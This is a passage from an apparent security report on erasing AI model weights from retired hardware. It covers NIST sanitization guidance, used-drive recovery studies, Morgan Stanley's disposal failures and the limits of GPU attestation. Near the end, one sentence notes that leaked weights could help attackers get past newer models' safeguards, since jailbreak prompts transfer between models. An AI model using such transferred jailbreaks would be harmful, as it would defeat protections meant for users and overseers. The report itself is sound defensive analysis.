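Clearing can be very weak. Some office equipment and phones offer only a factory reset, which may delete the references to files but leave the files themselves. NIST still counts this as clearing if the next user can't retrieve the data through the device's interface. A device could therefore meet the definition while still storing a complete model.

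Destruction has a stricter test than it may appear. A drive that no longer works is not destroyed, in NIST's terms, until a well-equipped laboratory could not recover its data. Jetico's *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021), which the erasure company updated in September 2026, gives a particle size of about 2 mm for disintegrating an SSD. Recent flash chips store roughly 20 gigabits per square millimeter, so a square fragment of that size could contain

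2 mm × 2 mm × 20 gigabits per mm² = 80 gigabits = 10 GB

That is 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 0.5% of a trillion-parameter model. Reading a broken chip would be extremely difficult, and nobody appears to have published a method for modern chips. But the figure helps explain why NIST has grown wary of shredders as drives have become denser.

### Choosing between them

The choice depends first on how much harm disclosure would cause, which federal agencies rate as low, moderate or high. They also consider whether they want to reuse the medium and whether it will leave their control. The type of medium matters later, when they choose a technique.

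The draft lets an owner clear a medium that holds moderately sensitive data and accept that someone with enough time and skill might recover some of the data. Jetico recommends clearing only for low-sensitivity data on devices that stay inside the organization, and purging for most devices that will be reused elsewhere. Jetico sells software for purging drives, so it has an interest in that advice, but NIST also favors purging over destruction where reuse, cost or the environment matters.

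Closed frontier weights belong at the top of any such scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centers that train frontier models, and expects attacks from capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders. NIST assumes that a nation-state has access to the best laboratory techniques. On those assumptions, clearing a drive that held such weights is not enough, even if the drive is only moving to another team, because an insider there might recover them.

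Read literally, one passage in the draft would exempt a drive full of a private company's weights from sanitization. Citing a policy of the National Security Agency (NSA), it exempts unclassified media that were never used in a classified system and hold no personal or official-use information. Elsewhere, however, the draft allows disposal without sanitization only if disclosure would neither harm the organization's mission or assets nor cause financial loss. The weights of a closed model that cost $100 million to train would hardly meet that condition.

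The draft also asks organizations to consider how long their data will remain sensitive. Agencies review their ratings at least every three years. That is slow for weights, because within that time a developer may publish a model or better models may make it obsolete. A developer could reasonably apply a weaker method to weights it has since published, but the same drive may also hold a newer model.

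### Who controls the medium

NIST treats a drive sent out for repair as still under the organization's control if the repair contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data on it. This is sensible for most records, but a technician who has signed a contract can still copy a terabyte of weights. A developer worried about theft would do better to treat any drive that leaves the building as out of its control.

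Rented hardware makes control harder to define. The draft gives the example of a data-center drive holding several customers' data when one customer leaves. The cloud company may sanitize only that customer's portion, partly because it keeps the drive. From the company's point of view, the drive has not left its control, but the developer whose weights were on it may never have controlled it. NIST prefers sanitizing the whole drive because data from one portion may have ended up in another, for example when the drive replaced a bad block.

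### A program instead of a list of techniques

The 2014 version had appendices that matched device types to techniques, and many organizations used it as a lookup table. The 2025 version drops nearly all of that. NIST now tells organizations to follow IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or another standard the organization approves. Cryptographic erase is the only technique NIST still explains in detail.

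Operators now look up the technique for a particular drive in IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard. According to Jetico, they can clear an NVMe drive by formatting or overwriting its user data, but to purge it they have to use the drive's sanitize command or cryptographic erase. The NSA's manual on storage devices covers the techniques for classified media, and the agency also publishes lists of destruction equipment it has evaluated.

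NIST now concentrates on the sanitization program, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records that an organization keeps for all its media. It draws on ISO/IEC 27040, an international storage security standard that treats sanitization as part of data governance. Under the NIST draft, the policy should match levels of sensitivity to minimum methods, assign responsibilities, require training and tool calibration, and set out what assurances the organization wants from drive makers. Organizations should plan for sanitization when they design a system, because the drives they buy determine which erasure methods they can use later.

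This approach suits model weights better than a list of techniques, because carefully wiping one drive leaves any copy on another intact. But it lets an organization choose its own standard, so saying that it follows SP 800-88 means little unless it also names the standard it approved.

### Checking the result

In NIST's terms, verification means checking whether the sanitization technique completed successfully, while validation means checking whether it removed the data well enough for the organization to accept the remaining risk.

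An operator verifies an erase command by checking the tool's completion status, any errors and the drive's health, and verifies physical destruction by inspecting the remains. Someone then validates the result by considering whether the technique suited the medium and the data, whether trained people used approved tools, and whether the operation covered everything. In one of NIST's examples, a shredder works properly but cuts a disc into pieces 50% larger than the organization allows, so the disc passes verification but fails validation.

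After an operator overwrites an SSD once, old weights may remain in the drive's spare capacity even though the software correctly reports that it wrote to every address. The operator should reject the overwrite and purge the drive.

In the 2025 version, NIST also stopped expecting operators to read back all or part of a drive after clearing or purging it, unless their own organization requires this. The change saves time, but it leaves verification heavily dependent on the status the drive reports. In 2011, Wei and colleagues tested a drive that reported a successful erase but had erased nothing, so an operator who checked only the completion status would have passed it.

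Reading a sample would catch a failure of that kind at almost no cost. Suppose a 1 TB model remains untouched on an 8 TB drive, where it takes up an eighth of the addresses. If the operator reads 100 addresses at random and compares them with the original file, the chance of missing the model completely is

(7/8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000016

or less than two in a million. Sampling would not find weights in the spare capacity, which ordinary reads cannot reach. Still, for a drive that has held a valuable model, a developer has good reason to keep the check that NIST made optional.

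### A certificate for each item

After sanitizing a medium, the organization should complete a certificate for it, on paper or electronically. BitRaser lists the main entries in the final version:

- the maker, model and serial number
- the type of medium and where it came from
- the method, the technique, and the tool with its version
- how someone verified the result
- the name, position, contact details and signature of the people who checked it, with the date and place

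The draft also includes the medium's destination, if known, and optionally where backups are stored. For weights, the backup location may be the most useful entry, because the operator could use it to find another complete copy.

How much to record depends on how sensitive the data is, and an organization with many media holding data of very low sensitivity may decide to skip the certificates. Someone wiping hundreds of drives can scan their bar codes into a tracking system. NIST notes that automatic records can be important where the media are hard to reach, as drives mounted deep inside a rack often are.

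### What the guidance leaves to the organization

The NIST draft assumes that an organization can correctly identify where its information is. It leaves this step out of scope but warns that an organization that skips it "will likely lose control" of some sensitive media. For weights, this is the hardest step, because an operator may not know that the copies in the caches, crash dumps, snapshots and offload files described earlier exist. No erasure method helps with a drive that nobody has listed.

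Memory gets much less attention than storage. NIST counts RAM as a storage medium, and its glossary entry *Storage*, for the final version, defines the term broadly enough to include a GPU's memory. But in the draft, NIST advises most organizations to concentrate on media that keep their contents without power. That is reasonable for an unplugged machine but less suitable for a cloud server that stays on between customers. In the 2014 version, NIST told operators to sanitize ordinary memory by removing all power, including any battery, but it dropped the appendix with that instruction from the 2025 version.

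Finally, certificates cover only sanitized items. NIST acknowledges in the draft that unless an organization tracks media from the day they arrive, its records cannot show whether it is sanitizing everything.

Suppose the operator with 500 servers in the earlier example bought one 8 TB drive for each and replaced 12 failed drives over three years, so it has owned 512 drives. When it retires the servers, it purges the 500 drives still inside and correctly completes a certificate for each. The certificates contain no record of the 12 failed drives, which could each hold the entire 1 TB model. To find them, the operator would have to compare the certificates with its purchase and repair records.

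*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Parts therefore leave throughout a cluster's life, often while engineers are hurrying to restart a job, and the tracking has to cover those parts too.

### Who has to follow it

NIST wrote SP 800-88 for US federal agencies. The federal standard FIPS 200 requires them to have a sanitization program, and NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes sanitizing or destroying media before they leave the organization. Separate rules, including the NSA's, cover systems that handle classified or other national security information. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary for everyone else.

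Contracts extend some of these rules to private companies. Contractors that hold certain sensitive government information must follow SP 800-171, which also requires sanitization. Its definition of the term is stricter on paper. NIST's *sanitize*, which collects definitions from several publications, shows that SP 800-171 requires making recovery "not possible", while SP 800-88 requires only making it infeasible. Cloud services that agencies use must also meet controls drawn from SP 800-53. These controls may protect the weights of a developer's model that runs on such a service, because sanitizing a whole drive removes everything on it.

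A private developer's weights do not appear to fall under any US federal rule that requires their owner to erase them from retired hardware. Several broader laws come close:

- US trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that sold unwiped drives would weaken its own case against anyone who used the weights.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer. The law does not prescribe a method of disposal. A developer that put one in its framework would have to follow it.
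- The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Leaving such a model on discarded drives would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the Act does not mention drives or sanitization.

Rules on personal data can also require erasure, though their purpose is to protect the people the data describes. A drive that holds both weights and customers' conversations might therefore have to be wiped because of the conversations.

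### Retiring one GPU server

Suppose an operator wants to sell the server from the earlier example to a refurbisher, so the equipment will leave the operator's control. The server has eight GPUs, 2 TB of host memory and an 8 TB NVMe drive that holds a 1 TB closed model. It also has a small boot drive and a DPU (a network card with its own flash storage).

The operator should first find every part that can store data. The draft suggests asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, a document that lists a product's memory parts and whether each keeps its contents without power. Manufacturers write these statements in different ways, so NIST advises comparing them carefully.

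| Part | What it could hold | What to do before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 TB data drive | The whole model, perhaps in several versions | Purge and read back a sample; destroy the drive if either step fails |
| Boot drive | Pieces of the model in swap or crash dumps | Same as the data drive |
| Memory of the eight GPUs | The whole model, at 125 GB per GPU, while the power is on | Cut the power |
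| Host memory | The whole model, while the power is on | Cut the power; treat any module that saves its contents to flash as a drive |
| DPU | Model files, if its software saved them | Purge its flash with the maker's procedure; remove and destroy the card if there is none |
| Firmware chips on the motherboard and GPUs | Settings and passwords, but normally no weights | Reset to factory settings and reinstall the firmware |
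| Drives replaced earlier | The whole model | Find each one in the records |

An operator with encrypted drives can destroy the keys before the server leaves its rack, then purge the drives again at a sanitization facility. NIST suggests a similar first step for office computers, so that a drive lost on the way to the facility is already unreadable.

A retired motherboard can be a security risk even if it holds no weights. It usually has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these controllers can leak credentials and that malicious firmware can survive a drive replacement. Passwords left on a retired board could help an attacker reach servers that are still running the model.

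The two drives and the DPU each need their own certificate, with a serial number. For the eight GPUs and 32 memory modules, one entry with the time someone disconnected the server would be enough. Taken literally, NIST's definitions would require an excessive 40 certificates for these parts, because memory would count as a storage medium and each medium would need its own certificate.

The operator could also destroy both drives instead of purging them. They are worth far less than the GPUs, so this would barely affect the sale price, and the operator would no longer need to trust the drives' firmware. For a very valuable model, destruction is probably the better choice.

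### What guidance on weight security adds

The priority recommendations in RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, the source of the five-level scale described earlier, include keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and using confidential computing. None is about retired hardware, but keeping fewer copies would make disposal easier because there would be fewer drives to find.

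More detailed standards are coming. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop on AI data center security includes a RAND standard for level 3 and an "overlay" for level 5 from the SL5 Task Force (NIST, 2026). NIST uses "overlay" to mean an adaptation of its SP 800-53 catalog to a particular kind of system. The catalog already has a control for sanitizing media, so an overlay that kept it would cover retired drives without a new rule.

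Guo and Tomlinson mention the risk of leftover data in GPU memory but give no advice on disposing of hardware. They conclude that AI data centers lack established security standards, and they intend their draft as groundwork for such standards, which the US government's AI Action Plan calls for.

Other US government advice does cover disposal. Verity Systems, which sells erasure equipment, describes NSA-led guidance on AI data security that recommends securely erasing storage devices that held AI data before retiring them, and refers readers to SP 800-88. Private companies can follow this guidance but are not required to.

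The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on keeping track of weights. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter promises to keep a registry of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights. It also promises to encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents without power. Signatories can instead use other measures that achieve the same aims.

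These promises deal with two of the hardest problems in disposal. The registry would supply the inventory that NIST assumes an organization already has, and encryption from the start would make cryptographic erase possible. The protection has to continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. But the code does not define secure deletion and has no measure for retiring a device, so a developer could remove a drive from its registry without recording how it erased it.

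ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, is more explicit about equipment. One control in its 2022 edition requires an organization to check that it has removed or securely overwritten sensitive data before disposing of or reusing equipment. Two others cover managing storage media up to disposal and deleting information that is no longer needed. An organization can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Auditors usually check only a sample of records, so a certificate is evidence that the process works but doesn't show what happened to every drive.

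### What developers have promised

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 all address the theft of weights, but none has a specific commitment to sanitize retired hardware.

Anthropic's policy from that year came closest, with a heading on "lifecycle security". The examples under it covered what enters the company's systems, such as buying hardware safely and checking the origin of software, but not retired equipment. Anthropic also said it would align with existing standards where appropriate, including SP 800-53, so that standard's media control might apply indirectly.

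OpenAI's framework listed threat modeling, layered defenses, access management, supply-chain security, operational security and audits. Disposal could fall under operational security, but OpenAI did not say so. Google DeepMind tied its recommended protection to RAND's security levels, so its framework has no more detail on retired hardware than RAND does.

Frameworks like these are short, so a company could dispose of drives carefully without saying so in one. All three companies hold ISO 27001 certificates for at least some of their services and have signed the EU code. They probably have internal disposal procedures, as large technology companies generally do. But none has published a commitment specific enough for an outsider to notice if the company broke it, such as a promise to purge or destroy every drive that has held unreleased weights and to account for each one by serial number.

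## What has been found on retired hardware?

Since 2003, researchers who bought used drives have recovered earlier owners' data from many of them, often from more than half of those they could read. Most of the drives seem to have come from homes and offices. The data described in published accounts includes documents, photographs and bank records, but no model weights. These accounts are still useful evidence of how disposal goes wrong, and one well-documented case involves a large company's data centers.

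### Two decades of used drives

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used drives for less than $1,000 from eBay and other sellers, and 129 of them worked. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, only 12 were free of old data, and on 28 the owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything. One drive came from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions. CBS News gives narrower counts of 69 working drives with recoverable files and 49 with significant personal information.

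The same sample therefore gives two very different failure rates:

not properly sanitized: (129 − 12) ÷ 129 ≈ 91%

with recoverable files: 69 ÷ 129 ≈ 53%

Later researchers also bought devices from strangers and ran recovery tools on them. The University of Glamorgan did this for the telecoms company BT (ITPro, *Sensitive data lurking on discarded hard drives*). The security company NCC Group did it for Britain's privacy regulator (Cluley, *11% of second hand hard drives contain personal information, study reveals*), and the University of Hertfordshire did it for Comparitech, a consumer technology website. James Conacher, a student at Abertay University, led another study (TechRadar, *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs*).

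Several other studies came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Blancco, which makes erasure software, ran one described in Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives* (2016) and published another with the data recovery company Ontrack (Blancco, 2019). Secure Data Recovery, which sells both recovery and destruction services, published *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* (2023).

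| Study | Who paid | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2003 | University research | 158 drives, 129 working | Recoverable files on 53% of working drives |
| Glamorgan, 2009 | BT | Over 300 drives | Sensitive data on over a third |
| NCC Group, 2012 | UK privacy regulator | 200 drives | Personal data on 11%, other data on 37%; 38% wiped, 14% unreadable |
| Blancco, 2016 | Erasure company | 200 drives | Leftover data on 78% |
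| Hertfordshire, 2018 | Comparitech | 200 drives | Recoverable data on 59%; 26% wiped, 16% unreadable |
| Blancco and Ontrack, 2019 | Erasure and recovery companies | 159 drives | Sensitive data on 42% |
| Conacher, 2021 | University research | 100 devices, mainly USB drives | All files recovered from 42, some from 26 |
| Secure Data Recovery, 2023 | Recovery and destruction company | 114 drives | Data on 37%; 31% wiped, 32% damaged or encrypted and not tried |

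Some of these percentages count any old data, while others count only sensitive data. Unreadable drives also distort them. Among readable drives, NCC Group found data on 56%, Hertfordshire on 69% and Secure Data Recovery on 55%.

Excluding unreadable drives also weakens Comparitech's claim that the problem is growing. Comparitech compares the 2018 result with a 2007 study that recovered data from 38% of drives, but 39% of the 2007 drives were unreadable. Among readable drives, the share with recoverable data rose only from 61% to 69%.

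Blancco sells products for wiping drives, so it has an interest in high figures, and its 2016 result is the highest in the table. According to StorageNewsletter, the buyers for the 2019 study excluded drives wiped with Blancco's products, which would tend to raise the share with data. But the university and regulator studies also found data on more than half of the readable devices, so commercial bias does not explain the general pattern.

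Many of the owners thought they had erased their drives. Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019) reported that every seller in the 2019 study claimed to have wiped the drive properly. Of Conacher's 100 devices, 98 looked empty. Garfinkel's *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2004) explained why data can remain on a drive that seems erased. The standard Windows format command wrote to only 0.11% of a 10 GB drive and left the rest in place.

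### How far the results apply to servers

Hertfordshire's sample had no SSDs, and most of the earlier drives were magnetic disks too. AI servers mainly use SSDs, which handle deleted data differently, so the failure rates in the table are a poor estimate for the drives in AI servers.

Disks from corporate servers provide closer evidence. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2024) reviews a group of studies that includes such disks and puts the share of disks with recoverable data at around 60%. The recovered data included confidential documents, databases and cryptocurrency keys. Companies were apparently no better than households at erasing their data.

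Flash chips can also be reused after a device is discarded. Schneider and colleagues describe recyclers in China who remove memory chips from discarded electronics and sell them to makers of cheap USB drives. A larger study, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), recovered earlier data from 76 of 1,211 low-cost USB drives that vendors had sold as new. It found no sign of recycled chips in 435 more expensive drives. If a company sends a dead SSD to a recycler without destroying its chips, the recycler could resell them in the same way, though a single chip would hold only part of a large model.

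### Passwords on network equipment

Routers and similar equipment have too little storage for a large model, but like retired motherboards, they can hold passwords that would help an attacker reach servers still running one. Forensics Wiki's *Residual data on used equipment* reports that Andrew Mason, a security consultant, bought a used Cisco remote-access device. The device still had the full configuration of a British local council, which had not deactivated it.

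The security company ESET reported a more systematic test in 2023. It bought 18 used corporate routers and found sensitive configuration data on nine, such as credentials for private network connections or scrambled administrator passwords. The sample is small, and ESET sells security products.

### Morgan Stanley's data centers

In 2016 the bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centers, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened to the equipment. It covers about 4,900 devices, many of which stored no data. The equipment included 53 disk arrays with about 1,000 drives in total. About 8,000 backup tapes also left one of the sites. Morgan Stanley accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

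Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist firm would wipe the devices and resell them, and the bank would receive 60% to 70% of the proceeds. The specialist logged each device in a database that the bank could read, but nobody at the bank looked at it.

Early in the project, the mover stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another company, which believed they had already been wiped. The buyer issued certificates of indemnification, which showed only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The mover emailed these certificates to Morgan Stanley as certificates of destruction. The bank did not review them and kept paying the mover for wiping that was not done.

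The buyer resold the drives. According to the trade publication E-Scrap News, they went to a third company, which destroyed some and auctioned others online. In October 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley to say that he had bought some of the drives and could read the bank's data. The bank bought them back.

In June 2021 the bank obtained 14 more drives, 13 of which held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. The vast majority of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order. The bank's only evidence that the 8,000 tapes had been destroyed was an email from the company that had bought the drives from the mover, and in that email the company also said that the lot number did not match.

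The arrays split each file across several drives, so reading a whole file requires most of the drives, in the right order. Morgan Stanley's policy advised against moving several drives from one array together without secure transport. The mover left the drives in their shelves, and the buyer resold the shelves with the drives inside. Keeping the drives together matters particularly for weights, because a model is useful only when nearly complete, while a customer's name and account number can fit in one fragment. A buyer with an intact shelf would have all the pieces in order.

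### Lost appliances and mismatched serial numbers

Morgan Stanley also lost devices when no dishonest contractor was involved. Its branches used network appliances that stored fragments of recently opened documents so that staff could reopen those documents faster. The bank retired 500 of these appliances in 2019 and found in early 2020 that four were missing. A wider inventory in 2021 showed that another 38 were missing.

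The appliances could encrypt their contents, but the bank did not turn on encryption until 2018. Even then, because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, the appliances encrypted only new or overwritten data, so older data stayed readable. An AI developer that turned on encryption only after storing its weights could have the same problem.

Even careful records can be hard to match. When the mover retired 61 servers in New Jersey in 2017, its first certificate did not list their 244 drives individually. The corrected certificate did, but its serial numbers differed from Morgan Stanley's because each drive had more than one and the two companies had recorded different ones. The mover had already destroyed the drives, so the bank had to confirm their identity through the manufacturers.

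### The cost

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted first. Its *Consent Order* (2020) listed failures to assess the risks, supervise contractors and keep an inventory of the customer data on the devices.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| OCC penalty, 2020 | $60 million |
| SEC penalty, 2022 | $35 million |
| Settlement with customers and its costs, 2022 | $68.2 million |
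| Settlement with six states, 2023 | $6.5 million |
| Total | $169.7 million |

Customers who sued Morgan Stanley alleged that it had canceled an earlier disposal contract with IBM to save about $100,000, according to E-Scrap News. The bank maintained that it knew of no misuse of the data.

The penalties were imposed under rules that protect customers' information. A developer that lost its own weights in the same way might not face them, so its main reason to be careful is the value of the model.

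### Which step failed

Garfinkel also traced some of his used drives back to their owners to find out why the data was still there. Together with the Morgan Stanley incidents, these cases show failures at different points:

| Case | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics manufacturer | Staff apparently followed a policy of clearing drives by formatting them | Erasure |
| Biotech startup | The company closed and nobody dealt with the data on its computers | Responsibility for erasure |
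| Chicago bank's cash machine | The upgrade contract did not specify how to wipe the old drive | Contractor |
| Morgan Stanley's two data centers | The mover dropped the wiping firm and sold unwiped drives | Contractor and resale |
| Morgan Stanley's New York City data center, 2016 | The bank could not establish which devices had left | Inventory |
| Morgan Stanley's branch appliances | The bank lost 42 devices and encrypted their data too late | Inventory and encryption |

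A better erasure method would have helped few of these owners, because nobody tried to erase the drives that leaked. The states' investigation of Morgan Stanley similarly found that adequate control of contractors and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $6.5 Million Settlement with Morgan Stanley* (2023).

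### How AI hardware leaves service

Large cloud companies describe stricter procedures than Morgan Stanley's. Google wipes retired drives in several steps with two independent checks, and shreds on site any that fail. Amazon keeps storage media under its control until it has decommissioned them using techniques from NIST's guidance. Microsoft wipes drives too, and destroys those it cannot wipe. These are the companies' own accounts, and Morgan Stanley also had a written policy. But destroying drives on site avoids handing them to movers and resellers, who caused most of the problems in Morgan Stanley's case.

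The parts that fail most often in an AI cluster are also the least likely to hold weights afterward. In 2024 Meta published a list of what had interrupted 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 interruptions, while SSDs caused three. At that rate, SSD faults would interrupt such a cluster about 20 times a year:

3 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 20

The comparison suggests that GPUs make up most warranty returns, although not every fault leads to a replacement and some drives fail without stopping a job. GPUs have no power when they reach the repairer, so their memory has almost certainly lost the weights. The few failed drives deserve far more attention, and server makers such as Dell and HPE sell support contracts that let customers keep them.

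Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing NVIDIA AI chips that US rules barred from export there, and that one firm handled up to 500 a month. Used GPUs can evidently pass through many hands outside the manufacturer's control. A buyer of loose GPUs gets no usable copy of a model, but a buyer of complete servers might if the seller left the drives inside. Microsoft reported reusing or recycling about 91% of its servers and components in 2024, so resale and reuse are normal even for companies that destroy some drives.

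Leasing can discourage a company from destroying drives, because the leasing company owns them and may charge for any that are not returned. Bankruptcy could be a greater risk, because lenders could take a failed company's servers after the staff who knew what was on them had left. Some smaller cloud companies, including CoreWeave, have borrowed billions of dollars against their GPUs. Garfinkel listed failing companies among the main sources of drives with old data, because nobody there was responsible for destroying it.

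### Why the lack of a known case proves little

That the used-drive studies mention no model weights is weak evidence that discarded equipment holds none. Their samples were tiny compared with the market. Owners retired about 150 million drives in 2002 alone, according to MIT News. If 10,000 drives out of a similar number had held valuable weights, a random sample of 200 would contain on average

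200 × 10,000 ÷ 150,000,000 ≈ 0.013

such drives. Researchers would need about 75 studies of that size to expect to buy even one, and cheap drives on eBay are not a random sample of data-center hardware.

Another reason is that most of the studies predate the boom in AI servers that began around 2023. Large operators typically expect servers to last five or six years, so many of the machines from that boom probably won't be retired until about 2028.

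A buyer might also fail to recognize weights. Recovery software can find a deleted photograph by the bytes that mark the start of its file type, and Garfinkel searched for patterns such as credit card numbers. A fragment from the middle of a weight file has no such pattern and looks like noise to anyone who does not know the format. Garfinkel suggested that few people reported finding data on used computers because most owners had erased it, because such finds were too common to be news, or because few buyers noticed. His own results ruled out the first reason.

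Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues surveyed 46 people in Switzerland who had bought used storage devices. Nearly a third had not checked for old data, 70% had formatted the device, and none had used forensic tools. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a casual buyer is unlikely to find weights. A thief who bought an AI company's old servers to look for weights would search much more thoroughly.

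Finally, someone who found valuable weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never learn of the loss. Morgan Stanley found out about its drives only because an honest buyer wrote to it.

### What old weights are worth

A model's commercial value falls quickly because newer models do the same work better or more cheaply. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, and computing prices stay the same, then

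cost to match an old model = original cost × 2^(−months ÷ 8)

If the cost of matching a model halves every 8 months, matching one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million after two years and about $550,000 after five. Some of Morgan Stanley's drives surfaced five years after they left its data centers. The 8-month figure is an estimate based on models released up to 2023, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

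A model's weights can lose their value to a thief even faster, because developers give some models away. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Few people have a reason to reconstruct an old closed model from a used drive once a free one is as good.

The danger declines more slowly, because old weights keep all their abilities. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack when it was new can still do so, although defenders may have improved since. Training checkpoints need particular care, since some date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Weights can also reveal passages of private training data that the model memorized. They may also help an attacker bypass a newer model's safeguards, since Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that prompts designed to defeat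 open models often also worked on closed ones.

The age of retired hardware is a poor guide to the value of the weights left on it. A five-year-old server may have run the developer's newest model in its last week of use, and a drive that fails during a model launch can leave the building when the weights on it are most valuable.

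## Why does attestation not show that no copy is left?

Attestation identifies a machine and the software it is running. Even an accurate report can't show that no copy of a model is left, because that requires knowing about every drive, memory device and backup that ever held one.

### How a checker reads an H100's report

The checker is usually a program inside the customer's protected virtual machine. It can examine the report itself or send it to a service that NVIDIA runs. Gu and colleagues and Nertney describe the main steps:

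1. The checker sends the GPU a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU includes it in the report. An old report would contain a different number, so nobody can pass one off as new.
2. The checker verifies a chain of five certificates that links the GPU to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The checker replaces NVIDIA's root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
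3. The checker uses one of these certificates to verify the signature on the report. A valid signature shows that the report came from that GPU and that nobody has altered it.
4. The checker reads the report's 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes. The checker compares these hashes with NVIDIA's reference values for the same versions of the driver and firmware.
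5. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work. NVIDIA's service returns its verdict as a signed token with an expiry time, and customers can apply their own rules before they accept it.

According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each file of reference values is a signed list of hashes for one version of the driver or firmware. The records have generic names such as "Measurement_1", so an outsider can tell that a record matches but can't easily tell what it covers.

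A mismatch can occur without tampering. When a channel to an H100's memory is faulty, NVIDIA can disable it permanently by programming fuses in the chip, which changes the measurements. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognize the change, so a sound GPU could fail the check.

### What a pass establishes

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the verdict. The current version has 31 detailed entries for each GPU, which fall into a few groups:

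| Entries in the verdict | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Certificates, with their expiry and revocation status | NVIDIA made the GPU and signed the reference values |
| Random number | The GPU produced this report for this check |
| Model, identifier, driver version and firmware version | Which GPU it is and which reference values apply |
| Result of comparing the measurements | The measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's values |
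| Secure boot and debugging status | Whether the GPU insists on signed firmware, and whether its debugging tools are off |

Attestation doesn't cover the contents of GPU memory, host memory or any drive, or what the GPU did before the check. It does show that the GPU is genuine and that its protections are on, which a customer needs to know before loading a valuable model.

The GPU measures its firmware and selected settings, but does not hash its whole memory. Hashing all of it would be impractical because the memory is large and its contents change constantly, so NVIDIA would have no reference value to compare with the result. If a program has released memory that still holds old weights, the measurements are the same as they would be if that memory were empty.

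### A server that passes every check

Suppose an engineer trains the 1 TB model from the earlier examples a little further on a server with eight GPUs and saves an unencrypted checkpoint to the server's 8 TB drive. A week later, the operator restarts the server in confidential mode to serve customers. A checker requests a report from each GPU and one from the CPU for the protected virtual machine.

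All nine attestation reports pass. They are accurate, and nothing has malfunctioned. The GPUs are genuine, their firmware is current, their settings are correct, and the reset has scrubbed their memory. But the checkpoint is still on the drive, and an administrator of the host machine can copy it with an ordinary command.

Reports like these don't show that no copy is left, for four separate reasons. These concern which devices a report covers, what time it describes, what kind of fact it contains, and whether any number of reports could together show that no copy is left.

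### The gap in scope

A GPU's attestation report covers only that GPU. Checkers can combine it with other reports. Intel, for example, offers a service that verifies the CPU's report, passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns both results in one token. The combined result covers the protected virtual machine and its GPU, but not the download cache on the host's drive, the checkpoint store on the network or backups.

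Attestation reports may not even cover the whole server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested confidential mode on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, which exchange data through switches that the host machine controls. A customer could verify the CPU's evidence, the GPUs' confidential mode and the apparent health of the connections, but not which control software the host was running or how it had programmed the switches.

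That server also had a 7.6 TB drive, enough for three complete copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. None of the evidence that Yin and Wang list describes the files on that drive.

Manufacturers could narrow this gap by making more devices attest. A drive that attested to its firmware would show a checker that the firmware was genuine, but not which files the drive held, because the firmware is the same on an empty drive and a full one.

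### The gap in time

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement does not cover what the machine ran before that launch. In the example, the engineer saved the checkpoint seven days before the launch that the checker examined, so the measurement does not cover the save.

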